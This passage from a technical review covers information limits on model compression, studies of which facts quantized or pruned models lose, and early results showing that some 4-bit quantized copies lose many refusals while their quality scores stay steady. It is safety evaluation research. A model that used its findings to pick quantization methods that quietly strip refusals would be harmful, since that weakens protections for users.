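But this count leaves out the embedding table, which stores one list of numbers for every entity and relation. The table grew with the number of entities, and at 49,920 facts it contained 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the six largest datasets came to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Basareh and colleagues also tried a smaller table with the same number of facts, 9,216, by using 64 relations instead of one and far fewer entities. The minimum width rose from 6 to 46. Their formula for the parameter count gives about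 2.2 bits per parameter for the model with the larger table and 1.8 for the other. So with a smaller table, the rest of the network stored more of the facts, at a similar number of bits per parameter.

Two more of their results bear on rare behaviours. Datasets in which some facts appeared far more often than others needed about the same width as uniform ones, but even the rarest fact appeared in every training step, for up to 40,000 steps. Models also needed less width for facts that followed from other facts, but only when the training settings were carefully tuned. This reduction disappeared when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned.

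At 2 bits per parameter, a student with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. A rule that took a million bits to describe would use 0.05% of that. This limit is far more likely to affect encyclopedic facts, which are practically endless, than to affect any single rule.

### Blurred facts and missing facts

A model that meets more facts than it can hold could store some exactly and drop the rest, or store all of them imprecisely. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out the limits for facts with no pattern in them. There are $N$ questions, each with $K$ possible answers, and chance alone decides which answer is right. The model sees the answers to $M$ of the questions, keeps at most $B$ bits, and then has to answer all $N$. Its expected error rate $\mathcal E$ satisfies

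$$\mathcal E\ \ge\ \frac MN\,\delta^\star\!\left(\frac BM\right)+\left(1-\frac MN\right)\left(1-\frac1K\right).$$

The first term is the error from compression. The function $\delta^\star(r)$ is the lowest error rate possible with $r$ bits per fact, found by solving the right-or-wrong formula of the previous section for $D$. It reaches zero at $r=\log_2K$. The second term is the error from missing coverage. The model can only guess on questions it never saw, so it gets them wrong with probability $1-1/K$.

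The proof starts from the fact that a memory of $B$ bits can carry at most $B$ bits of information about the answers. The model's replies to the questions it has seen depend on the answers only through that memory, so by the data processing inequality they also carry at most $B$ bits. By Shannon's theorem, replies with an average error of $D$ must carry at least $R(D)$ bits per answer, because the $M$ answers are independent. Hence $R(D)\le B/M$, which gives a lower bound on $D$.

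If each fact has ten possible answers, storing it exactly takes $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. Consider a model that was trained on every fact but has capacity for only half that, 1.66 bits per fact. If it stores half the facts exactly and guesses the rest, it is wrong $\tfrac12\times0.9=45\%$ of the time. If it instead stores every fact imprecisely, the lowest possible error rate is about 26%.

Blurring still beats exact storage when there is much less memory. Wang and colleagues consider 5,000 ten-way facts and 160 bits. Exact storage holds 48 facts, and guessing the rest brings the total to about 543 correct answers. Blurring can get about 845 right if the writer and the reader of the memory share a list of $2^{160}$ randomly filled answer sheets. A typical sheet has 500 correct answers, but the best has around 845, and 160 bits are enough to identify it. No real network contains such a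 list, and the theorem doesn't count it towards the 160 bits. The bound shows what is possible with unlimited computation, and a trained model may fall far short of it.

When facts are equally frequent and answers are scored right or wrong, the theory predicts that a small model does better to store every fact imprecisely than to store some exactly and drop the rest, because the first bits used on a fact improve accuracy most. Under log loss the two strategies do equally well. When frequencies are unequal, accuracy on rare facts is still barely better than chance. A small copy of this kind would be unreliable on a wide range of facts, with no sharp boundary between what it knows and what it has lost.

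The theorem also assumes that the model needs no memory to record which questions it has seen. Recording that can take more memory than storing the answers. Marking 500 questions out of 5,000 takes about 2,300 bits, almost fifteen times the 160-bit memory in the example.

Wang and colleagues then taught real models random facts of this type, with an invented name as the question and a digit from 0 to 9 as the answer. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, and varied its size through a setting called rank. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, got a larger share of the taught facts wrong as their number grew, but larger adapters could hold more facts before the error rose. The smallest adapter got 5% wrong with 512 facts and 70% with 8,192. The largest got only 10.5% wrong with 8,192 facts, but 71% with 28,672. On names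 that were not in the training data, models got close to 90% wrong, the error rate expected from guessing.

These results follow the pattern the theorem predicts, but the adapters probably weren't full. The smallest has about 3 million weights, and 8,192 facts with ten possible values each contain only 27,000 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. Each fact also appeared only 20 times in training. Judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's results, too little training explains the results at least as well as too little capacity. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a rough proxy for memory and don't equate it with $B$.

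A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,048 facts had an error rate of 5% on questions worded as in training and 20% on paraphrases. A model may therefore recall a weakly stored fact when the wording is familiar but fail when the question is rephrased.

Another test measured how much capacity a shared rule saves. In one dataset every answer was independent, and in the other each base fact determined the answers to ten questions. At about 8,000 questions, the error was 45% with independent answers and 9% with the shared rule. The saving was less than tenfold, though. With 2,868 base facts determining the answers to 28,672 questions, the error was 56%, higher than with 8,192 independent facts. Applying a rule evidently takes some extra storage or training, while the theorem assumes that the rules are already known and take neither.

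### Confident false positives

The coverage-compression theorem makes the model pick one of $K$ answers to a proper question. A different problem is to judge whether a claim is true at all, when true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat this as membership testing: the model has to tell a random set of known facts from everything else, and it gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of its confidence on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on non-facts. As facts become an ever smaller share of all claims, the memory required per fact approaches the minimum of

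$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)$$

over all pairs of distributions that meet the permitted error levels.

If log loss measures the errors, there is exactly one best solution. Every fact gets the same confidence $x^*$. Most non-facts get zero, but a share $q^*$ of them also get $x^*$, and the memory per fact comes to

$$\log_2\frac1{q^*}\ \text{bits}.$$

A short fingerprint of each fact works in much the same way. With 10-bit fingerprints, one false claim in 1,024 matches some stored fact, and the memory contains nothing to distinguish the two. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false matches, but no confidence threshold can remove them without also rejecting the stored facts. If the claims are 13-digit numbers, about ten billion false ones would pass with 10-bit fingerprints.

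So the best small memory under log loss keeps every fact but adds some false ones. A model that only has to say yes or no can also accept more of one error to reduce the other. Accepting every fact and one non-fact in 1,024 takes 10 bits per fact. If the model may miss a tenth of the facts, the formula gives 8.5 bits at the same false-positive rate. Having no false positives would take infinitely many bits per fact, unless the model rejects everything.

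Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some other strings the same high confidence as the real ones. The distance between the two distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made, and the models used nearly 2 bits of memory per parameter. The researchers then trained adapters for a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In these runs, the distance was 14–22% above the minimum. The rank-4 adapters stored about 0.17 bits per weight, roughly twenty times the load at which Wang and colleagues' smallest adapter was failing. This is another sign that the smallest adapter's failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

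If a model had to memorise forbidden requests as an arbitrary list, the same theorem would apply to refusal, and with too little memory it would refuse the listed requests and some harmless ones too. The theorem doesn't cover real harmful requests, because they have a lot in common and a model doesn't need to memorise them one by one. But it does show that too little memory doesn't necessarily make a model more permissive.

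### The width of a student

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) attributes the shortage of capacity to a network's width, whereas a limit on bits doesn't specify where in the network the shortage occurs. The paper measures capacity in features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that each represent some property of the text, such as being part of a legal document. A network can represent many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, because they then rarely interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition.

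Let each feature be inactive a share $\alpha$ of the time, its sparsity. Borrowing from compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, Sarkar and Deka put the number of features per dimension at

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}}.$$

The formula gives about 3 features per dimension if features are active half the time, and about 22 if they are active 1% of the time. It makes sense only for sparse features. For features that are nearly always active, the result grows without limit, even though such features can't share dimensions at all.

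A student of width $d_S$ can then hold $F_S=d_S\,g(\alpha)$ features, rounded down. With the teacher's $F$ features ranked from most to least important, the theorem says that the student's loss cannot fall below

$$L^*(d_S)=\sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F}I_i\,\mathbb E[x_i^2],$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $\mathbb E[x_i^2]$ its mean squared activation. The argument is short: whatever a layer fails to pass on, later layers cannot recover, so every feature that doesn't fit adds its full importance to the loss. The teacher's features all fit once the width reaches $F/g(\alpha)$.

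The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features, an assumption Sarkar and Deka take from earlier work on very small networks. They again measure importance as a feature's mean squared activation, which depends on how often and how strongly the feature is active, much like the product $p_is_i^2$ in the previous section. This doesn't measure how much the feature affects the output, let alone how much it matters to a user. If training allocated width in some other way, the student might lose the same number of features but a quite different set of them.

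The formula was tested on small artificial networks whose features were known. Over 48 configurations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured floors, but according to the paper they were systematically too high. A lower bound can't exceed the quantity it bounds, so the formula is better read as an estimate that ranks the configurations well.

The main test used Pythia-410M, an open research model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Its features were counted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from 32,768. In the middle layer, 28,665 of these directions were in use, with about 218 active on an average token. That gives $\alpha\approx0.992$ and room for nearly 27 features per dimension, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to hold them all. The count excludes directions active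 on fewer than one token in 100,000, so the prediction leaves out the rarest features, even if the autoencoder found them.

Sarkar and Deka then distilled Pythia-410M into five students of the same depth, using KL divergence. Each student's floor is the loss at which it levelled off, in nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits).

| Student width | Parameters | Features predicted to fit | Measured floor (nats) |
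|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The narrowest student should lose 25,219 features, or 88%. The widest should lose almost nothing, yet its measured floor is still 0.586 nats. Sarkar and Deka treat this remainder as a baseline independent of width. A straight line from predicted to measured floors fits very well if it includes this baseline ($R^2=0.993$), but very poorly otherwise.

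A good fit to five points is modest evidence when two of the line's constants were fitted to those same points. The students also differ in total size by a factor of 22, so a limit on bits per parameter would predict the same ranking of students. The paper reports a second curve that fits slightly better, $11.6\,d_S^{-0.47}+0.13$. It predicts that a student twice as wide as the teacher would get down to about 0.45 nats, while the first fit predicts no gain from the extra width. Short training may explain part of the baseline, since the students were trained on about half a billion tokens, while EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, trained the teacher on about 300 billion.

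To find out what the narrow students had lost, Sarkar and Deka trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six broad properties of a text from the network's internal activity: whether the text is a question, is in French, contains code, or concerns sport, law or medicine. All six remained detectable even at width 128. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.1% for sport and from 99.4% to 98.9% for French, and rose for code. Their explanation is that hundreds of features support each broad property, so enough survive, and that the floor comes from thousands of fine distinctions that each matter very little.

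That may well be right, but the experiment didn't look for the individual features that the theorem predicts will be lost. Most of the six properties are easy to detect from word choice, so they are an easy test, and a probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. The study also didn't test any safety behaviour, and could hardly have done so, because Pythia-410M wasn't trained to refuse requests. If "this request is harmful" is a broad property like "this text is about medicine", a narrow student might still represent it, but that doesn't mean the student would refuse the request.

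### What the receiver already has

All these capacities assume that the copy starts from nothing, whereas a pretrained student has to learn only the information it lacks. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured this saving directly on compressed chat transcripts. A language model can compress text, and the better it predicts the text, the fewer bits it takes to record it, provided that the receiver has the same model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on both ends, transcripts shrank to 18% of their original size. They shrank to 9% when both ends also had an adapter trained on chats about the same topic, and to 13% with an adapter for the wrong topic. These figures exclude the size of the adapters, because the receiver has them in advance.

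The experiment in the title compresses much further, because the receiver no longer needs the exact text. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus, a large Anthropic model, answers them, and Haiku tries again. A receiver with an identical copy of Haiku can regenerate the attempt and the questions, so only the ten answers have to be sent, at one bit each. By the paper's measure, Opus's full answers would have taken thousands of bits. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on its second attempt on three easier kinds of benchmark, and 7% to 38% on three harder ones.

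Most of that improvement didn't come from Opus. Haiku did nearly as well in a control run where it answered its own questions, so no bits came from the larger model. In the control run it recovered 19% of the problems in grade-school mathematics, compared with 23% with Opus's help, and 36% compared with 38% on a programming benchmark. On competition mathematics the control did better, at 11% compared with 7%. The largest benefit from Opus was 9 percentage points, in geometry. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, so even that benefit may have come partly from the solution.

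When Opus wrote the questions too, recovery on the programming benchmark rose to 52%. But a receiver that has only Haiku can't regenerate Opus's questions, so the sender would have to transmit them too, and the exchange would take more than ten bits.

The control suggests that Haiku already had much of what it needed, and that a second attempt with some structure was enough to bring it out.

The saving is limited to what the receiver's knowledge helps to predict. Guo and Li's pretrained model started much closer to a good solution than their networks trained from scratch, and converged much faster. But it ended no nearer to the theoretical minimum, because general knowledge of books doesn't help predict which ISBNs are on an arbitrary list. Five random digits take 16.6 bits however capable the receiver is, so ten yes-or-no answers can't convey them.

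## Experiments on rare knowledge: does compression remove the tail first?

Facts are a good test of whether compression removes rare things first, because researchers can estimate how common each fact is. A famous city's Wikipedia page gets far more views than a village's, and training text presumably mentions the city more often. Refusals have no comparable public count. Experiments on facts have produced conflicting results, partly because they define rarity and measure loss differently.

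### Pruned image classifiers

The suspicion that compression harms performance on a small, unusual part of the data goes back to work on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the study's 5% threshold. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and affected 637 classes. Quantization to 8 bits affected fewer, 119 or 144 depending on the method.

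The study then identified images on which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, this happened on 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. Pruning probably didn't cause all of these changes. Storing the weights at 16 bits hardly affected accuracy but still changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, so many of the images may be near-ties, where any change to the networks can switch the answer. The unpruned networks got only about 40% of the affected images right. Human volunteers found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. They also thought that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. These images are hard and atypical, which is different from being rare. ImageNet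 has roughly similar numbers of training photographs in each class, so class frequency is unlikely to explain the result.

A follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), used data with known frequencies. Its network classified celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network wrongly labelled people as blond rose by half for men and by 6% for women. The paper concludes that compression sacrifices performance on low-frequency attributes to preserve average accuracy.

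But those errors concern men who aren't blond, who are a common group. Whether pruning hurt blond men, the rare group, more than blond women depends on the measure. By the paper's figures, the original network missed 62.7% of blond men and the pruned one missed about 67.9%. Among blond women, misses rose from 19.1% to about 26.8%. The rise was larger for women in percentage points (7.7 against 5.3), but larger for men as a share of the people the original had recognised (14% against 10%).

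### Popular facts and obscure ones

The broadest test on language models is *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026). Wu and colleagues applied 11 quantization and pruning methods, most at several strengths, to three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of questions from memory. PopQA has about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database, which Wu and colleagues divided into equal thirds (head, middle and tail) by the page views of each question's subject. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics, grouped by similar measures of popularity.

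If $A_g$ is the original's accuracy on group $g$ and $\hat A_g$ the copy's, the group's retention is $r_g=\hat A_g/A_g$. With $r$ as the same ratio for all questions together, the relative retention shift is

$$RS_g=100\,(r_g-r).$$

If a copy keeps 80% of the original's accuracy overall and 90% of its accuracy on the tail, the tail's shift is +10 points. The shift would be negative if compression removed the tail first.

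On PopQA it was positive in 104 of 105 combinations of model, method and strength, and the head's shift was negative in 92. The shifts varied greatly in size. With three common quantizers at 4 bits, every group's retention stayed within 5.3 points of overall retention. With pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small block, the tail's retention was 22.7 to 39.5 points above overall retention and the head's was 3.6 to 14.4 points below. Popular facts were still the most accurate in nearly every copy that worked at all, but they usually lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that compression systematically erases the tail first. The pattern was weaker on Head-to-Tail, where the tail retained more than the head in 82 of 105 combinations and the head's shift was negative in only 49.

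Retention doesn't measure only what a copy has kept, because it also counts questions that the original got wrong and the copy gets right. If $L_g$ is the share of the original's correct answers that the copy loses, and $G_g$ is the number of newly correct answers divided by the number originally correct, then

$$r_g=1-L_g+G_g.$$

Questions that only the compressed model gets right raise the tail's retention much more than the head's, because the original model answered far fewer tail questions correctly. The original Llama model scored 26% on PopQA, with a gap of about 30 points between the head and the other two groups, so it must have got roughly 46% of head questions right and 16% of the rest. If compression happens to turn 1% of wrong answers into right ones in every group, the tail's retention rises by about 5 points and the head's by only 1. That difference is nearly as large as the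 shifts under ordinary 4-bit quantization.

Wu and colleagues also report the losses alone, as a share of the answers the original model had right. On PopQA, the head still lost more than the tail in 93 of 105 combinations, so new correct answers don't explain the result there. On Head-to-Tail, the head lost more in only 48 combinations. The tail had the better retention in 82, so in at least 34 of those its lead depended on questions that the original got wrong and the compressed model got right.

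*The Truth is in There* (2023) had earlier found gains of this kind among rare facts. It replaced selected weight matrices with simpler approximations and examined the questions that the model answered correctly only after the change. Most of the recovered facts were rare, judged by how often the training data mentioned them, a more direct measure than page views. The removed components had sometimes pointed to a wrong answer of the right type. Compression can evidently uncover a rare fact that the original model stored but didn't produce. However, these gains came from changing chosen layers, and ordinary compression spreads its damage more widely.

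### Facts that few models know

In September 2026, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found the opposite for a different kind of quantization in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded activations, the values a network computes as it processes text, to 4 bits. A few activations are far larger than the rest and would force coarse rounding on all of them, so they first applied a rotation that spreads out the large values. In the main comparison, they left the weights at full precision.

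Four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters answered 2,000 trivia questions from memory. At the best compression settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. After compression, each model missed 139 to 164 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 44 to 58 it had previously missed. To estimate how firmly a model stored each fact, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three uncompressed models also answered the question correctly. Three of the models lost 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model had given and 6–9% of those that all three others had given. The smallest model lost 43% and 19%, respectively.

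The copies lost more of the facts that no other model knew, even among questions the original models answered with similar confidence. The researchers measured the probability each original model gave to the correct answer and divided the questions into quartiles by this confidence. Within each quartile, the copies lost 38–56% of the answers that no other model knew and 9–12% of those that every model knew. In a regression with both measures, each additional model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46, and the original model's own confidence added almost nothing.

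Luck could still account for part of this. If one model in four gets a question right, the answer may have been a guess, and almost any disturbance will change a guess. Such changes should produce about as many new correct answers as lost ones. There were about a third as many gains as losses, so roughly a third of the losses were probably changed guesses, and the rest looks like real damage.

The damage isn't specific to rounding. On Llama-3.2-3B, rounding without tuning lost 227 of the original's 777 correct answers. Random noise of the same overall power lost 506, at nearly the same perplexity, and again hit little-known facts hardest. Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that the harm from any disturbance of the activations falls on rare knowledge.

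This evidence doesn't support the bit-budget explanation, although it looks like tail-first loss. The weights were unchanged, so the copy's file still held everything the original's did, but the rounded computation failed to retrieve the facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes why training may store rare facts weakly. A fact that appears seldom contributes few updates to the weights, later updates for common material can overwrite them, and when many features share the same dimensions, interference affects the rare ones most. Rare facts can therefore be the first to fail even when a copy has room for them.

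### Possible reconciliations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu's percentages and Wu and colleagues' loss rates are both shares of the answers that the original model got right, so the distinction between absolute and relative loss doesn't resolve the conflict. On this measure, the September study found large losses at the rare end, while the August study usually found larger losses at the popular end of PopQA.

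Whether a study compresses weights or activations might matter, and the papers checked this only in part. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded the weights to 4 bits, the loss on one trivia test rose from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, and they report that all their conclusions held. But they always rounded the activations too, whereas Wu and colleagues compressed only weights. Neither study ran the other's setting on the same questions.

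The two definitions of rarity differ more. Page views measure how popular a question's subject is, while the count of other models measures how reliably language models answer the question. Popularity doesn't determine how easily a fact is learned, since even famous people have obscure facts about them. There is also a selection effect, because a model answers few tail questions correctly, and the facts it gets right may be unusually well learned for their popularity. This is inference, as neither paper compared the two definitions. Wu and colleagues could compare them using their existing results, since their three models answered the same questions.

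Guessable answers might explain both results, though again neither study tested this. PopQA asks for facts such as a place's country or a player's sport, which a model can often infer from the name, and its scoring rule accepts any response that contains one of the listed answers. Suppose that 10 percentage points of accuracy in each group come from guesses that survive compression, and that the copy loses half of everything else. With the accuracies estimated above, the head falls from 46% to 28%, keeping 61% of its accuracy, while the tail falls from 16% to 13%, keeping 81%. The tail appears to hold up far better even though the copy lost the same fraction of real knowledge in both groups. In the September study, all four models would tend to make the same easy guess, so the question would count as widely known and its answer would survive compression there too.

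Results on the middle third of PopQA give this some support. The original models did about as badly there as on the tail. But when Wu and colleagues removed 5% of Llama's layers, the copy lost 38–40% of its correct answers in the middle and head groups and only 19% in the tail. If popularity determined the loss, the middle group's loss should be between the other two. The results fit better if the tail has a different mix of questions, with more answers that a model can guess.

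Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because two October studies also used PopQA and did find larger losses on obscure subjects. They compressed lookup tables, which some recent models use to store part of their knowledge outside the main network. The model uses the last few tokens of the text to select which rows to read, then multiplies what it reads by a number called the gate and adds the result to its computation.

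Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, rounded the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about 1 bit per value. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.24 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 points for the most popular quarter. The relative difference is probably larger, because models usually start with lower accuracy on obscure subjects. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compressed the tables of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 2 bits. Average accuracy on PopQA barely changed (36.4% compared with 36.3%). But among the questions the original model answered correctly, the compressed copy was more likely to fail on those about less popular subjects. The regression coefficient for popularity was −0.43 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.12).

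| Study | What the researchers compressed | Measure of rarity | Facts that suffered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weights throughout the network | Page views (PopQA) | Popular, in 93 of 105 copies |
| Wu and colleagues | Weights throughout the network | Mixed signs of popularity (Head-to-Tail) | No clear order |
| Sathyanarayanan and Xu | Activations, in some runs also weights | Number of other models that know the fact | Little known |
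| Chen and colleagues | Lookup tables | Popularity (PopQA) | Obscure |
| Han and colleagues | Lookup tables | Popularity (PopQA) | Obscure |

The tables are a special case because these models depend on them most for rare names. When DeepSeek's model reads "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", its gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of "Pianoplayers". The original model correctly answers Anthony Burgess, but the copy with 1-bit tables answers Ellen Gilchrist. Chen and colleagues used the gate and the size of the row to estimate how much each lookup contributes to the output error. In one set of lookups, rows that appeared more than a thousand times in a sample of text received 32% of the reads but accounted for under 4% of the estimated error.

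The copy in this example had treated all rows alike, so the tail's losses were not caused by a quantizer giving its bits to the head. Giving extra bits to the most frequently read rows helped, but less than giving them to lookups chosen at random. Chen and colleagues found that refining the 41% of lookups with the most common rows removed 26% of the error that refining all lookups would remove, while refining a random 41% removed 41%. The water-filling formula allows for this because it multiplies frequency by the squared size of the effect, and common rows here have small effects.

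These experiments fit better with the idea that compression removes weakly stored facts first than with a general rule that it removes the least popular facts first. Popularity seems to predict weakness in some models and tests but not in others. Where the damage falls in the network also matters. Decision margins may measure weakness more directly than popularity or agreement among models.

### Smaller models and easier tests

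Training a smaller model is different from pruning or rounding a trained one, and there the tail does seem to go first. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size ($R^2=0.91$), with larger models answering more of the obscure questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model had answered and a stronger one had missed, which somewhat favoured this result. Still, a small student may resemble a model trained at its own size more than a pruned copy of its teacher.

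Whether a loss shows up depends on the test. *UniComp* (2026) found that quantized models kept more than 97% of the original score on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Recognising the right answer among a few options is easier than producing it from memory, so a model can still answer correctly when the fact is weakly stored. *ACE-Compression* (2026) breaks scores down by ability and reports that coarse, short-range abilities hold up better than fine-grained and long-tail ones. It also reports that average scores can stay acceptable after the abilities behind them have weakened.

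### Confidence in newly wrong answers

A copy that has lost a fact usually gives another plausible answer, as with Ellen Gilchrist, and the probability it assigns to that answer is often little warning of the error. Wu and colleagues measured this on the questions that the original answered correctly and the copy got wrong. They took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and rescaled it so that about 60% of answers with a score of 0.6 are correct.

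Rounding Llama's weights to 4 bits with GPTQ made 22% of its correct PopQA answers wrong. The median confidence in the new wrong answers was 0.50 for the tail, 0.56 for the middle and 0.60 for the head (the most popular facts). On Head-to-Tail the three medians were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.67. Across all the copies, the head's median was higher than the tail's in 55 of 105 cases on PopQA and in 78 on Head-to-Tail.

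Half of all answers with a score of 0.5 should be wrong, and this selection contains only wrong answers, so the score isn't in itself a fault. But the uncompressed model was right about a quarter of the time on PopQA, so a lightly compressed copy's confidence should average about a quarter or slightly less if it is properly scaled. By that estimate, the newly wrong answers had about twice the confidence of the copy's typical answer. A user who trusted only the copy's more confident answers would keep many of these errors.

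Confidence did collapse in some badly damaged copies. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 97% of its correct PopQA answers, and its median confidence on lost tail and head facts was about 0.03. The usual measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, improved in 100 of the 105 PopQA copies. Some of the largest improvements were in models that had stopped working, because confidence and accuracy match well when both are close to zero.

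## Experiments on refusal: what quantization changes

Quantization is the cleanest test of whether having too few bits makes a model lose its refusals. Researchers can send the same request to the original and quantized models and compare the replies. They can set the number of bits per weight directly, and plain rounding involves no new training. A distilled student usually differs from its teacher in size, earlier training and training text, so it is much harder to tell why a refusal was lost.

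If having too few bits removes refusals early, a copy should lose them while it still does well on ordinary tasks. Copies with fewer bits should refuse less than copies with more. And if 4 bits per weight are too few for one copy of a model, they should also be too few for other copies of that model made with similar care.

### Refusals lost while quality holds

Engineers often take a stable quality score as a sign that a compressed model's safety is intact. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on six open models from four families, with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Each model came in up to nine formats, for a total of 51 combinations (45 copies and 6 baselines). Seven formats were llama.cpp files, from 16 bits down to a nominal 2, and the other two were GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. Before rounding the weights, AWQ rescales them to protect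 those that receive the strongest inputs in its calibration text.

Every combination answered 735 prompts on ordinary tasks such as summarising, coding and creative writing. Among the quality scores, BERTScore compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L compares their wording, and a third score measures coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get round a model's refusal), questions that invite common falsehoods, and questions that test for social bias.

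A copy counts as a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition. Another missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
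| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost safety in a way that an ordinary quality check would have missed. Two more, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so the check would have caught them.

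The llama.cpp files behaved roughly as a bit limit predicts. No file at 4 bits or more changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to an automatic judge (a language model that labelled each reply), although one of the six 4-bit files still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. The largest change was 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. AWQ and GPTQ did not follow this pattern. Their largest changes at 4 bits were 56.8 and 51.4 points, each more than three times that of the worst 2-bit llama.cpp file.

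Software may account for part of this difference. The llama.cpp files ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in others, and different programs can wrap the same request in different chat formats. The study seems to have compared all copies of a model with a single baseline. The two copies that lost the most refusals also gained 8 points in quality. Rounding rarely improves a model, so this gain suggests that something besides the rounding had changed.

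The size of the falls also depends on how refusals are counted. The refusal rates in the table appear to come from a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which covers the same models and formats, gives the worst copy's fall as 68 points by refusal rate, but 44 when the judge confirms the refusals. By the judge's labels, the 3-bit file in the table would not reach the 10-point threshold, since no 3-bit file moved by more than 8.2 points. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all ten classifications stayed the same.

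Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the formats of each model. All 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, as expected if quality carried little information about safety. If two measures were unrelated, their correlation would have the same sign in all six models only about 3% of the time.

The way a copy words its refusals was more informative. Copies that had lost many refusals also began the remaining ones in more varied ways and made them longer. Kadadekar turned this into a screening index, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

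$$\mathrm{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\phi_i.$$

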